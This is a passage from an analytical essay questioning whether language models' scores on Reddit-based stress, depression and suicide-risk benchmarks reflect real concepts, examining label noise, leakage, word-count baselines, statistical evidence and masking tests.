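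### The same posts, labelled for depression

The depression dataset, DepSeverity, comes from Naseem, Dunn and colleagues (2022), in *Early Identification of Depression Severity Levels on Reddit Using Ordinal Classification*. Its posts are Dreaddit's posts. According to Xu and colleagues, two annotators followed the DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, and sorted them into minimal, mild, moderate and severe depression. For the yes-or-no task, anything from mild upwards counts as depressed. That is about 27% of the training posts. (Xu and colleagues print 17.1%, but their own figures for the three upper levels add up to 27.0%.)

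The label is a judgement, informed by the DSM-5, of how depressed the writer of a post sounds. A post cannot show that its writer meets the manual's criteria, which include how long the symptoms have lasted.

The stress and depression tests are also not independent evidence, because they use the same posts. About 52% of the posts are labelled "stressed" and 27% "depressed". If every depressed post were also stressed, a program that detected stress perfectly and labelled every stressed post "depressed" would find all the depressed posts and wrongly flag about a third of the others. Its balanced accuracy on depression would be 0.83, the highest possible for this method. When Xu and colleagues tuned Alpaca on Dreaddit's stress labels alone, it scored 0.720 on depression, about the same as GPT-4's zero-shot score of 0.719. Alpaca may have benefited from seeing some of the same posts in training,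 since the two datasets' training and test portions differ in size and so cannot match exactly. Still, a model can score 0.72 on this test without a concept of depression distinct from stress.

### Five hundred users, four psychiatrists

Psychiatrists labelled CSSRS-Suicide, so it has the best-qualified annotators of the four datasets. *Characterization of Time-variant and Time-invariant Assessment of Suicidality* (Gaur, Aribandi and colleagues, 2021) reports the psychiatrists' agreement as 0.79 between pairs and 0.69 for the whole group, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Each user has one label for all their posts, about 32 on average, so the label doesn't describe their state of mind on any particular day.

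The problem is the "indicator" group, which the Columbia scale doesn't have. Gaur and colleagues added it for users who mention known risk factors, such as a divorce, a chronic illness or a loved one's suicide, while sympathising with someone else, and who express no wish to harm themselves. They say these users would be false positives if counted as having active ideation. But Xu and colleagues count them as a yes in the yes-or-no "suicide risk" task.

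One wording of the prompt asks whether the poster wants to die by suicide. The correct answer for an indicator user is no, but the labels count these users as a yes. That might be defensible if the question were about risk factors. Of the 100 users in the test set, 75 are labelled yes, and 16 of those are indicators. A judge who answered the question perfectly would therefore say yes for only 59 of the 75 and score a balanced accuracy of 0.89.

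Gaur and colleagues later dropped the indicator group because the psychiatrists disagreed too much when they labelled its posts individually. This removed 52 users, but the version Xu and colleagues used has about 99 users in that group, so the psychiatrists or the team seem to have moved dozens of people to other groups between the two versions.

### Which forum was it?

For the SDCNL dataset, Haque, Reddi and Giallanza (2021) downloaded 1,895 posts from two Reddit forums, as they describe in *Deep Learning for Suicide and Depression Identification with Unsupervised Label Correction*. They labelled posts from r/SuicideWatch "suicidal" and posts from r/Depression "depressed", without anyone reading the posts to decide. Xu and colleagues instead write that Haque and colleagues labelled suicidal thoughts "through manual annotation". Xu and colleagues also say that they chose datasets with expert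 annotation or supervision and avoided weak labels.

The "suicidal ideation" test is therefore a test of where a post appeared. The forum is related to the concept, since many people write on r/SuicideWatch because they are having suicidal thoughts. But someone without such thoughts might post there to ask how to support a friend, and a model that correctly answers no will be marked wrong. Someone on r/Depression may mention a passive wish to be dead, which is the lowest level of suicidal ideation on the Columbia scale. A model that correctly answers yes to that post will also be marked wrong.

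Correct answers are just as hard to interpret, because a model may have detected suicidal thoughts or may only have detected features typical of one forum, perhaps how the writer addresses readers or what kind of help they ask for. Haque and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are unreliable, since each writer chooses the forum and may overstate or understate their condition. They add that without true labels, there is no way to measure how many of the labels are wrong.

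Sorting people by how a researcher found them can also introduce differences unrelated to mental health. *Then and Now* (Harrigian and Dredze, 2022) re-examined a well-known Twitter dataset whose depressed group consisted of people who had disclosed a diagnosis. That group had a surplus of fan accounts for Harry Styles and Demi Lovato, and the comparison group had unusually many daily horoscopes, so a classifier could gain accuracy by detecting horoscopes.

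Labels from clinicians are rare in this field. Tang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AI in the Wild*, analysed 67 studies that predict depression from social media. Human annotation supplied 76.5% of the labels, self-report questionnaires 10.3%, clinicians or medical records 7.4% and users' own disclosures 5.9%. Their human annotation category includes partly automated tags based on Reddit's own labels, so it does not clearly separate the two kinds of label. Xu and colleagues blurred the same distinction with SDCNL.

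### When the input gives the answer away

A forum label can at least be wrong in ways that a model cannot predict. Label leakage is the opposite problem. The input reveals the label, or someone made the label from the input, so a program can solve the task without having the concept.

Haque and colleagues created an example of this when they tried to correct the labels in SDCNL. They turned each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its text, and compressed the embeddings. An algorithm then sorted the posts into two clusters without using the forum labels. Where it assigned a post to a cluster with more than 90% confidence, the cluster's label replaced the forum's. They then trained a classifier on embeddings of the posts. Their chosen classifier was 72.24% accurate with the forum labels and 93.08% accurate with the new labels, which were also applied to the test posts.

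The new labels came from clustering the text of the posts, and the classifier's input was an embedding of that same text. The classifier could therefore score well by learning the boundary between the clusters, whatever they represented. Accuracy would also have gone up if the clusters had separated long posts from short ones.

The published figures show how much the labels changed. Accuracy $A$, precision $P$ and recall $R$ together fix the share of test posts that carry the positive label:

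$$\pi = \frac{1 - A}{1 - 2R + R/P}$$

This gives 51% for the forum labels, which matches the actual split, and 76% for the new labels. If "suicidal" remained the positive class, the procedure relabelled at least half of the depression-forum test posts as suicidal, and a program that always answered "suicidal" would be right 76% of the time under the new labels.

Haque and colleagues defend the method by pointing to datasets with known labels. When they deliberately corrupted labels in a set of film reviews and in CSSRS-Suicide, the clustering repaired more than half of the errors and wrongly changed fewer than 10% of the labels. In one check they corrupted 20% of the CSSRS-Suicide training labels, and correcting them raised a classifier's accuracy from 58% to 71% on a test set whose labels they had left alone. That is a fair experiment, and it does suggest that the method can help with training.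 But random corruption is easier to undo than errors that follow from people's reasons for choosing a forum, and on SDCNL they changed the test labels as well. (They also describe CSSRS-Suicide as 500 posts from r/depression, when it is 500 users, found through r/SuicideWatch.)

The leak doesn't affect the zero-shot scores. Xu and colleagues' test set is 50.9% suicidal, so they must have used the forum labels.

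In the other case, the clues came from an interviewer. DAIC-WOZ is a set of 189 interviews conducted by Ellie, an animated character controlled by a person in another room. Ellie had 191 possible prompts, and the depression labels came from a questionnaire the participants filled in. Several teams had reported better results when they gave their models Ellie's side of the conversation as well as the participant's. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, suspected that these models relied too much on Ellie's side, so they trained models on it alone.

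Given only the prompts from the interviewer, Ellie, one model reached a macro-F1 of 0.84 and another 0.88. Given only the participants' words, they scored 0.72 and 0.85. The first model still scored 0.84 with only the second half of Ellie's prompts, which included questions about past mental health problems, but dropped to 0.60 with only the first half. In one interview, a participant said yes when Ellie asked about a diagnosis of depression, and Ellie then asked how long ago it was, whether they still went to therapy and why they had stopped. Ellie would have no reason to ask most of these questions after a no, so a model could infer the participant's answer from them.

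That evaluation had only 35 interviews, 12 of them with depressed participants. The leak is real, but *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, a follow-up by Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), shows that how much a model gains from it varies. In an Italian set of 116 interviews, a model given only the interviewer's words scored 0.98, against 0.79 for the same kind of model given only the participant's. On DAIC-WOZ's separate test set, that kind of model did worse with Ellie's words than with the participant's (0.53 against 0.68), while a model that relied more on keywords did slightly better with Ellie's (0.62 against 0.59).

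These models learned the shortcut from labelled interviews, which a zero-shot model doesn't get. A zero-shot model might still find it, because when an interviewer asks whether someone still goes to therapy, any reader can infer that the person has been in therapy. Reddit posts have no interviewer, but a writer who names the forum in a post would similarly reveal its SDCNL label.

### Do tests of one concept agree?

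If a model has internalised depression, it should recognise it in more than one dataset. Xu and colleagues tried their models on three extra ones: Red-Sam, which consists of Reddit posts with depression labels from two experts; Twt-60Users, tweets with depression labels from two annotators; and SAD, short messages that people wrote about sources of stress. These are balanced accuracies, zero-shot, with each model's best prompt:

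| Concept and dataset | GPT-4 (2023) | LLaMA2 | FLAN-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress, Dreaddit | 0.725 | 0.720 | 0.663 |
| Stress, SAD | 0.854 | 0.704 | 0.767 |
| Depression, DepSeverity | 0.719 | 0.711 | 0.674 |
| Depression, Red-Sam | 0.511 | 0.574 | 0.563 |
| Depression, Twt-60Users | 0.566 | 0.736 | 0.613 |

The two stress tests give reasonably consistent results, but the depression tests don't. GPT-4 has the highest score of the three on DepSeverity and the lowest on Red-Sam, where it is barely above chance on more than 3,000 posts.

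Red-Sam's labels may be poor, or at least measure something other than what DepSeverity's do. All six models that Xu and colleagues tested zero-shot scored between 0.51 and 0.58 on Red-Sam, and the two that they had tuned on other mental health data reached only about 0.60. Low scores from every model are a reason to suspect the test. Alternatively, the models may lack the concept and do well on DepSeverity for a reason specific to that dataset, such as recognising stress.

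The Twt-60Users results make it harder to blame the labels for every low score. LLaMA2 scored 0.736 there, so the labels must follow something that a model can detect in a tweet, yet GPT-4 scored only 0.566. This doesn't show that GPT-4 lacked the concept. The tweets average 15 tokens (words or fragments of words), and a model with a high threshold for answering yes might not label anyone depressed on so little evidence. A model that almost always answers no gets a balanced accuracy near 0.5 however well it understands depression. So does a model that answers yes to almost every post on Red-Sam, where all the posts come from forums about mental health, loneliness and stress. Distinguishing a badly placed threshold from a missing concept would require the recall for each class, or the model's confidence in each answer.

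Xu and colleagues also tuned Alpaca on one dataset at a time and tested it on the others. If two datasets measure the same thing, training on one should help with the other.

| Tuned on | Stress (Dreaddit) | Depression (DepSeverity) | Ideation (SDCNL) | Suicide risk (CSSRS-Suicide) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mental health data | 0.593 | 0.522 | 0.493 | 0.518 |
| Dreaddit | 0.823 | 0.720 | 0.474 | 0.720 |
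| DepSeverity | 0.618 | 0.733 | 0.493 | 0.753 |
| SDCNL | 0.468 | 0.461 | 0.730 | 0.573 |
| CSSRS-Suicide | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.753 |

After training on psychiatrists' ratings of suicide risk, Alpaca was still at chance on SDCNL's suicidal ideation. It scored exactly 0.500 there and on stress and depression too, which is the score a model gets by giving the same answer to every post. About 79% of the users in the CSSRS-Suicide training data count as a yes, so Alpaca may have learned to say yes to any post from another dataset. If so, the result is little evidence for or against either set of labels.

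Training on SDCNL and testing on CSSRS-Suicide is more informative. SDCNL is nominally about suicidal ideation, but it was the least useful training set for predicting suicide risk. Alpaca scored 0.573 on CSSRS-Suicide after training on SDCNL, 0.720 after training on stress data and 0.753 after training on depression data, which was as high as when it trained on CSSRS-Suicide itself. The test had only 100 users, but the gap between 0.573 and 0.753 is probably too large to be chance.

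This result is what we would expect if SDCNL's labels mainly taught Alpaca to tell two forums apart. It is also consistent with Alpaca lacking the concept of suicidal ideation. If Alpaca had already grasped the concept, the SDCNL examples should have needed only to show it which answer to give, and the skill should have carried over to CSSRS-Suicide. A third explanation is that the two tests require different distinctions. The negative examples in SDCNL come from people who are depressed, whereas those in CSSRS-Suicide come mostly from people helping others. General distress therefore separates the classes in CSSRS-Suicide but hardly at all in SDCNL, so a model could learn either distinction properly and be little better at the other.

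Agreement between tests would not show what their labels measure either. Kearns analysed a large collection of benchmark results and found that, in the standard analysis, the main factor behind the scores appeared to reflect model size. Two tests may therefore rank models in the same order only because bigger models do better at both.

### What noisy labels can hide

Bad labels don't only cast doubt on good scores. They can also make a capable model look mediocre. Suppose that the two classes are equally large, that a share $e$ of the labels is wrong, and that the errors are random. A model whose answers are really right with probability $a$ will then have a measured score of

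$$s = a(1 - e) + (1 - a)e, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a = \frac{s - e}{1 - 2e}$$

GPT-4 scored 0.644 on SDCNL with the basic prompt. Haque and colleagues cite estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of the labels in real-world datasets are wrong. GPT-4's true accuracy would be 0.67 if 8% of SDCNL's labels were wrong, 0.79 if 25% were, and 1 if 35.6% were. The actual error rate is unknown, so the score could reflect anything from a weak grasp of the concept to a complete one. On Dreaddit, where the ceiling is somewhere between 0.84 and 0.97, the same calculation adjusts GPT-4's basic-prompt score from 0.70 to between 0.71 and 0.79.

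This correction works only if the model's mistakes are unrelated to the labels' mistakes, and they may well be related. Crowd workers who read about an eviction and a vet's bill may mark the writer as stressed because the situation is stressful, and a model may do the same. If both are wrong, the model's error counts as a correct answer and the score overstates its ability. Tang and colleagues found that models did significantly worse with labels from questionnaires and clinicians than with labels from crowds. Shared errors could explain this gap, but the clinical tasks may also be harder, because a questionnaire or a diagnosis can reflect symptoms that the person never posted about.

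## Could counting words produce the same scores?

Even if every label were right, a program might predict most of them from single words, because people under stress choose different words from people who aren't. The third premise of the inference, that only a grasp of the concept explains the score, would then be false. Researchers can check this by training a program that only counts words and testing it on the same posts the language model was given.

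### How a word counter works

A bag-of-words classifier turns each post into a list of how many times each word occurs, and discards the order. Training on labelled posts gives every word $w$ a weight $\beta_w$, which is positive if the word is more common in stressed posts and negative if it is rarer. For a new post that contains each word $n_w$ times, the program calculates

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \sum_w n_w \beta_w$$

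and answers "stressed" if the result is above zero. In one simple version, naive Bayes, a word's weight is the logarithm of its frequency in stressed text divided by its frequency in the rest.

The program uses no knowledge of English, so it would score exactly as before if someone replaced each distinct word in Dreaddit with its own random number. It also can't distinguish "I am stressed and she is not" from "She is stressed and I am not", which contain the same seven words. Many versions also count short runs of words, called n-grams, so that "I am not" gets its own weight. That separates the two sentences, but only by giving the program another item to count.

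Word counts are informative on Dreaddit. Turcan and McKeown measured its vocabulary with LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a set of word lists that psychologists compiled for categories such as sadness and social life:

| Share of all words | Stressed segments | Other segments |
|---|---|---|
| First-person singular ("I", "my") | 9.81% | 6.53% |
| Negative emotion | 3.54% | 1.75% |
| Positive emotion | 1.77% | 2.78% |
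| Social | 8.35% | 11.15% |

First-person words are 1.5 times as common in stressed text as in unstressed text, and negative emotion words are twice as common. No single word can show whether a segment is stressed, but a segment has about a hundred words, and the small differences add up.

The soup post from earlier, whose writer has exams, rent due and a calm evening, shows how this goes wrong. It has 38 words. Seven are "I", "I'm" or "my", and none plainly expresses a negative emotion. A naive Bayes program that used only the first two rows of the table, and started from even odds, would calculate

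$$\left(\frac{9.81}{6.53}\right)^{7} \times \left(\frac{86.65}{91.72}\right)^{31} \approx 3.0$$

where the second fraction compares how common all other words are in the two kinds of text. The program would give odds of three to one that the writer is stressed, purely because the writer uses "I" and "my" so often.

Turcan and McKeown concluded that stress detection is "a highly lexical problem" because adding LIWC scores to a classifier consistently helped, while adding information about grammar did not. Their best word-based classifier combined word vectors (lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together) with just three LIWC scores. Its F1 on the stressed class was 0.798, not significantly different from BERT's 0.807. (The precision and recall printed beside the 0.798 give 0.785.) Words are therefore enough to get a good score on Dreaddit, but this doesn't show that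 stress itself is a matter of words. Turcan and McKeown say both classifiers had trouble when a writer was looking back on a bad time or describing someone else's.

### The scores side by side

The simplest trained model in their results counts single words and runs of up to three. They report its precision as 0.7249 and its recall as 0.7642. Since 369 of the 715 test segments are stressed, the recall means that it found 282 of them, and the precision means that it answered "stressed" 389 times. Subtraction gives the rest:

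| | Answer: stressed | Answer: not stressed |
|---|---|---|
| Label: stressed (369) | 282 | 87 |
| Label: not stressed (346) | 107 | 239 |

F1 is 0.744 for the stressed class and 0.711 for the other, so macro-F1 is 0.73.

A similar reconstruction works for SDCNL. Haque and colleagues tried 42 combinations of text representation and classifier on the forum labels. One of them weights each word by how often it occurs in the post and how rare it is elsewhere (TF-IDF), then passes the weights to a support-vector machine, an algorithm that looks for the widest gap between two classes. Its accuracy was 70.45%, its recall 74.09% and its precision 69.76%. On 379 test posts, these figures mean that it recognised 143 of the 193 posts from the suicide forum and 124 of the 186 from the depression forum. Balanced accuracy and macro-F1 are both 0.70. (The same results list an "area under the curve" of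 0.51 for this classifier, which would mean that it ranks posts no better than chance. That is hard to reconcile with 70% accuracy, but the other three figures fit one table of whole numbers, so they are probably right.)

These are the word counters' macro-F1 scores beside the zero-shot scores that Jia and colleagues report:

| | Labelled training posts | Stress (Dreaddit) | Suicidal ideation (SDCNL) |
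|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer every time | none | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Five small models, mean | none | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, best small model | none | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4 | none | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Word counter | 2,838 / 1,516 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| BERT | 2,838 | 0.78 | – |

On stress, the word counter scores higher than all five small models. On SDCNL, it scores one point above their average and four points below the best of them.

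Whether GPT-4 beats the word counter depends on which of its reported scores are right. Jia and colleagues credit their GPT-4 figures to another study, but that study reports lower ones. Its highest balanced accuracy for GPT-4 on stress is 0.725, against 0.727 for the word counter. On SDCNL, GPT-4 scores 0.644 with the basic prompt, six points below the word counter.

With 379 posts, six points could be luck. The standard error of a proportion $p$ measured on $n$ posts is

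$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which is 0.023 for the word counter and 0.025 for GPT-4, so each score is uncertain by nearly five points either way at the usual 95% level. If the two made their errors independently, the gap would be about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the conventional threshold. They probably found many of the same posts difficult, which would make the gap more significant, but only a post-by-post comparison of their answers could establish that. Picking this word counter also flatters the method slightly, because it was the most accurate of nine that combined a plain count of words with a standard non-neural classifier. The nine ranged from 63% to 70%, and eight of them were above 64.4%.

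Hassan (2026), in *The Divergence Hypothesis*, later found a similar result on the same 715 Dreaddit segments. A simple classifier using 154 features, 110 of which count words from LIWC-style categories, reached a macro-F1 of 0.739. Another simple classifier, based on counts of 500 short strings of letters, scored only 0.634.

*Identifying Effective Strategies in Prompt Evolution for Stress and Emotion Prediction* (Yi, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tests automatic prompt improvement, in which a model answers labelled examples, reviews its mistakes and rewrites its own instructions. The best of six methods gave Qwen3-8B a mean macro-F1 of 0.678 on 200 Dreaddit segments. This is below the word counter's 0.73, but the difference could be due to chance in a sample this small.

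Yi and colleagues also cite another study, in which a model classified about 89% of Dreaddit passages correctly using a prompt that its developers had refined with psychologists' guidance. That is far above the word counter's 73%, so the model was probably doing more than counting words, at least once it had been told what to look for. Such a prompt may also convey what Dreaddit's annotators counted as stress, which the plain question "Is the poster stressed?" does not.

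### A fairer rival

All these comparisons put the language models at a disadvantage. The word counters learned from thousands of labelled posts, while a zero-shot model got none and had to rely on its earlier training. The word counters could also learn quirks of the dataset that have nothing to do with stress. A zero-shot model could have learned those quirks only if the labelled posts had leaked into its own training data.

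This is a good reply. The word counters show that the labels are predictable from words, so the tests don't require the concept, but that doesn't show that a zero-shot model predicts the labels the same way.

The reply doesn't establish what kind of knowledge the model gained from pre-training. In the billions of sentences a model is trained on, people who write "I can't cope" often also write "stressed". A model could learn those associations without seeing Dreaddit, then apply them when asked about stress. This knowledge would come from pre-training, but it would be "internalised" only in the weakest of the four senses.

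Dataset quirks probably explain little of the word counter's success on stress. *Detection and Analysis of Stress-Related Posts in Reddit Acamedic Communities* (2023) trained a bag-of-words classifier on Dreaddit. It was 77.78% accurate on that dataset and 72% accurate on a small new set of posts labelled by five people, including a psychologist, so most of what it had learned carried over. Quirks are a more plausible explanation for success on SDCNL's forum labels, since training on them helped so little in predicting the psychiatrists' labels.

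A fair comparison would use a method that draws on general information about words but none about the dataset. One option is a keyword list written in advance. Another is what *Sentiment analysis for software engineering* (2026) calls embedding-based zero-shot classification. A model converts the post and each possible label into vectors (lists of numbers), and the program picks the label whose vector is closest in direction to the post's. The program doesn't prompt the model with a question. *STEP-EZ* (2021) applies this method to symptoms of depression in tweets, using several descriptions of each symptom instead of a single label. Jia and colleagues tested neither option.

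Turcan and McKeown's statistics do allow a rough estimate for a very crude keyword list. The three LIWC scores in their best classifier each had a correlation with the stress labels of between 0.4 and 0.5 in size, and one of the three is simply the share of words on the "I" list. Suppose a program answers "stressed" whenever a post's share is above the average for all posts. If the share follows a bell curve of the same width in both classes, and the classes are equally large, a correlation of $r$ gives a balanced accuracy of

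$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is 0.67 for a correlation of 0.4 and 0.72 for 0.5. Real posts won't follow the curve exactly, so the true figure could be a few points lower or higher. The program needs no labelled posts to set its cut-off. Turcan and McKeown chose the "I" list after seeing Dreaddit's labels, but psychologists had already linked distress to first-person pronouns, so someone could have chosen it beforehand.

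If the estimate is about right, counting "I" and "my" detects stress roughly as well as asking a small language model, which scores 0.64 on average and 0.70 at best. Counting pronouns doesn't require a concept of stress, so a similar score wouldn't show that the model has one.

The closest published comparison for suicidal language is Bloom, Treves and colleagues' *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* (2026). They adapted existing word lists to the way teenagers write, including slang and abbreviations, then tested the new list on 171,468 entries that 22 teenagers had typed on their phones. Trained raters had marked 749 of these entries as suicide-related. The researchers also had GPT-4o mini judge the same entries, with some examples in its prompt.

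| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list for teenagers | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.51 |

GPT-4o mini found as many of the suicide-related entries as the best word list, but it raised more than twice as many false alarms, roughly 1,150 against 490. Bloom and colleagues developed that list on other entries from the same project, which gave it an advantage that a zero-shot model lacks. The ready-made lists are closer to a fair comparison, and they did worse than GPT-4o mini.

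Their task also suits a word list because the raters were looking for language about suicide, which includes jokes and worries about friends. Staff later coded a larger set of entries that the list had flagged. Of the suicide-related entries, only about 14.5% expressed the writer's own current, active and sincere suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and about 20% were jokes or exaggeration. A list can find entries about suicide, but distinguishing jokes from disclosures requires more than a list. Human coding of the entries with first-person language was also more strongly associated with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour than the list's output was.

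### How much should a score change anyone's mind?

The argument so far compares two explanations of one result. Probability theory has a standard way to do this. Let $C$ be the hypothesis that the model applies the concept of stress, $W$ the hypothesis that it only associates words with the label, and $S$ the score. Then

$$\frac{P(C \mid S)}{P(W \mid S)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(W)} \times \frac{P(S \mid C)}{P(S \mid W)}$$

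The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how many times as probable the score is if the model has the concept than if it only associates words. If the ratio is 1, even a high score doesn't change the odds.

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from any experiment:

| Result | Probability if concept | Probability if words only | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 between 0.60 and 0.70 on Dreaddit | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.6 |
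| At least 80% right on posts where word counting fails | 0.60 | 0.02 | 30 |

In the first row, a model with the concept has a fair chance of a mediocre score, since noisy labels, a badly placed threshold or the one-digit answer could all hold it back. A word-associating model is more likely to get a mediocre score, because such programs typically score at about that level. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely would then lower the probability that the model has the concept from 50% to 38%. After the second result, the same person would put it at 97%.

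Readers may dispute the 0.30 and the 0.50, but anyone arguing for a ratio well above 1 in the first row would have to explain why a program that only associates words would rarely score between 0.60 and 0.70. Several trained programs of this kind have scored in that range or higher.

More tests of the same kind don't help much. If six independent tasks each gave a ratio of 1.2, the combined ratio would be $1.2^6$, or about 3. The six tasks that Jia and colleagues used are not independent, so their combined ratio would probably be lower.

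The same score is very strong evidence that the small models weren't guessing at random. A program that guessed at random on Dreaddit would score about 0.50 with a standard error of 0.019, so 0.64 is more than seven standard errors away. Comparing the models with the naive baseline that Jia and colleagues report rules out random guessing but no other explanation.

### Severe tests and shortcuts

According to the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo, a claim has passed a severe test only if the result fits the claim and the test would very probably have given a worse result if the claim were false. Passing an exam that everyone passes does not show much about a student's knowledge, even if the student knows the subject perfectly.

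Mayo distrusts likelihood comparisons on their own, because someone can always invent a rival hypothesis that fits the data perfectly. For example, if we suppose that a model was bound to give exactly the answers it gave, those answers were certain, and no other hypothesis can have a higher likelihood. Severity depends instead on how often the procedure would let a false claim through.

On Dreaddit, the claim that the model does better than guessing passes a severe test, but the claim that it has the concept of stress does not, because a program without the concept would quite probably have scored as well.

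A model can do well on a test that isn't severe by using a shortcut. In 2019, Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen studied models that decide whether one sentence implies another. BERT did well on the standard test, but the researchers suspected that it often answered yes just because the second sentence reused words from the first. They wrote examples in which this shortcut gives the wrong answer. For instance, "The doctor near the actor danced" does not imply "The actor danced". BERT got most of these examples wrong.

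In 2020, Robert Geirhos and colleagues argued that many failures of neural networks have this form, which they called shortcut learning. A shortcut is a rule that works on the usual test but fails when conditions change. One of their examples is a network that recognises cows by the grass around them and so misses a cow on a beach.

Both groups studied networks trained on labelled examples of the task, which is how a network usually learns to associate grass with cows. A zero-shot model gets no labelled examples in its prompt, but it could still use a shortcut learned from general text, where evictions and exams are often mentioned alongside stress.

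There are inconclusive signs of this in newer models. Yi and colleagues report that in the study with the psychologists, 90% of the errors with the initial prompt were false positives. In their own experiments, the instructions associated with gains included looking for emotional evidence and separating current from past distress. A model that reacts to stressful topics would make those errors and benefit from those instructions, but so would a model that understood stress and set its threshold too low.

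*Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) is a harder test for word counting because every post is about suicide, so a program can't succeed just by recognising the topic. A psychiatrist, who had also written the definitions and the prompt, sorted 516 posts from a suicide forum into four levels of severity: indicator, ideation, behavior and attempt. The word counter was trained on four-fifths of the posts at a time and classified the rest, while the language models worked zero-shot with the full definitions.

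| | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Word counter | 0.568 | 0.400 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.516 | 0.505 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.524 | 0.520 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.591 | 0.562 |

The word counter was more accurate than two of the three language models but far behind all of them on macro-F1. It never labelled a post "ideation", the smallest group with 54 posts, so it scored zero on that group, but it made up for this in accuracy by doing well on the larger groups. Macro-F1 is the more relevant measure of whether a model has the concept of suicidal ideation, because a program that never gives that answer can't be said to recognise it.

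That is some evidence that the language models can do what a word counter can't, but it is weaker than the gap suggests. The word counter had only about 43 examples of ideation to learn from in each round, and more might have helped. Ideation was also the hardest group for every method, with F1 scores no higher than about 0.32. And the models were given definitions that named the distinctions to look for, so the result reflects how well they can apply a definition, which doesn't require already knowing those distinctions.

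Kim, Imieye and Yin (2025), in *Interpretable Depression Detection from Social Media Text Using LLM-Derived Embeddings*, found almost the reverse pattern for depression. They compared zero-shot models with trained classifiers, some of which used psycholinguistic features, on several social media datasets. The zero-shot models were good at detecting whether depression was present and generalised well across datasets, but struggled to judge its severity. Performance that generalises is less easily explained by the peculiarities of one dataset, though general word associations would also carry over.

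A more direct check would compare errors instead of scores, because two equally accurate classifiers can get different posts wrong. Turcan and McKeown reported enough data to do this for BERT and their best word-based classifier. Each misclassified 154 of the 715 segments, and they disagreed on 104. With only two possible answers, exactly one classifier was wrong in each disagreement, so they must have shared 102 errors. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have shared about 33.

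The word-based classifier also got wrong two-thirds of the segments that BERT got wrong. Part of the overlap must come from the labels, because the annotators had often disagreed on the segments that the classifiers got wrong. Anyone with a zero-shot model's answers could make the same comparison, preferably on segments where the annotators were unanimous.

One such segment describes a woman who keeps forgiving an abusive partner and blames herself. The writer keeps telling her she deserves better. The segment is full of words associated with distress, but the distress is someone else's, and every annotator marked the writer as not stressed. BERT classified it correctly, but the word-based classifier did not. A few hundred segments like that would make a far more severe test than the 715 that Dreaddit provides.

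## What happens when the wording changes?

The segment about the abusive partner is useful because its words suggest one answer and its meaning another. In most posts the two agree, so a score on ordinary posts can't show which of them a model follows. An experimenter can separate them by changing the words and keeping the meaning, for example by rewriting "I'm so stressed" as "I haven't slept properly since Monday and my jaw aches". A model that judges by meaning should give both versions the same answer. Its answer should change if the experimenter keeps almost all the words but changes the meaning, for example by making the post about the writer's sister.

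A model has to pass both tests, keeping its answer when an edit preserves the meaning and reversing it when an edit changes the meaning. A program that always answers "stressed" would pass the first test, and one that reverses its answer after any edit would pass the second.

These tests have an advantage over comparing scores because the two versions of a post share a topic, a style and a forum. If the model answers them differently, the edit must be the reason.

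### Taking the words out

The simplest edit is masking, in which researchers delete or blank out the words that most obviously reveal the label and check how far the score falls.

*MATCHA* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a classifier with and without clinical terms, using 1.8 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network. The study grouped users who had posted in communities for seven disorders by disorder, and trained the classifier to distinguish each group from a comparison group. When the names of disorders and other clinical terms were masked, average macro-F1 fell from 0.953 to 0.936 on posts from those communities. On the same users' ordinary posts, which contain such terms much less often (4.6% of posts against 19.7%), it fell from 0.842 to 0.833.

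The classifier weighted words by TF-IDF and added up the results, so it could learn only which words go with which group. It kept its score with clinical terms masked because many other words also predict the group, not because it had learned something deeper than the names of disorders. Some of those words may have nothing to do with mental health. Jin and colleagues found their comparison group by searching for 20 everyday words, including "breakfast", "shopping" and "hot pot", and masking clinical terms leaves those words in place.

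Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DepressionAgent*, tried masking on a zero-shot system. It uses Qwen3-Omni, a model that accepts text, sound and video, in several roles. Some copies describe a video's transcript, voice and picture, and others argue for and against depression before the system gives a verdict. The researchers ran it on 885 YouTube video diaries and edited only the transcripts:

| Transcript | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
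|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 92.4% | 92.7% | 93.7% |
| Depression-related words removed | 90.2% | 93.0% | 89.0% |
| Sentences with those words removed | 86.9% | 92.9% | 82.7% |

Removing whole sentences nearly tripled the share of depression videos that the system missed, from about 6% to about 17%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that explicit language helps the system but doesn't fully account for its performance, which seems right. The soundtrack still contained the removed words, which weakens the test, although the copy of the model that processed the audio had instructions to describe only how the person spoke. Voice and picture without any transcript gave only 63.8% accuracy, so most of the 86.9% accuracy that remained after the removal probably came from the rest of the transcript. Masking can't show whether the system understood the rest of the transcript or matched other words in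 it.

The fall in recall is also ambiguous, because masking removes evidence along with the cue. When someone says on camera that they have been depressed since March, they give the viewer direct evidence of depression. A psychiatrist who read the transcript without that sentence would also miss more cases, but we wouldn't conclude that the psychiatrist lacked the concept.

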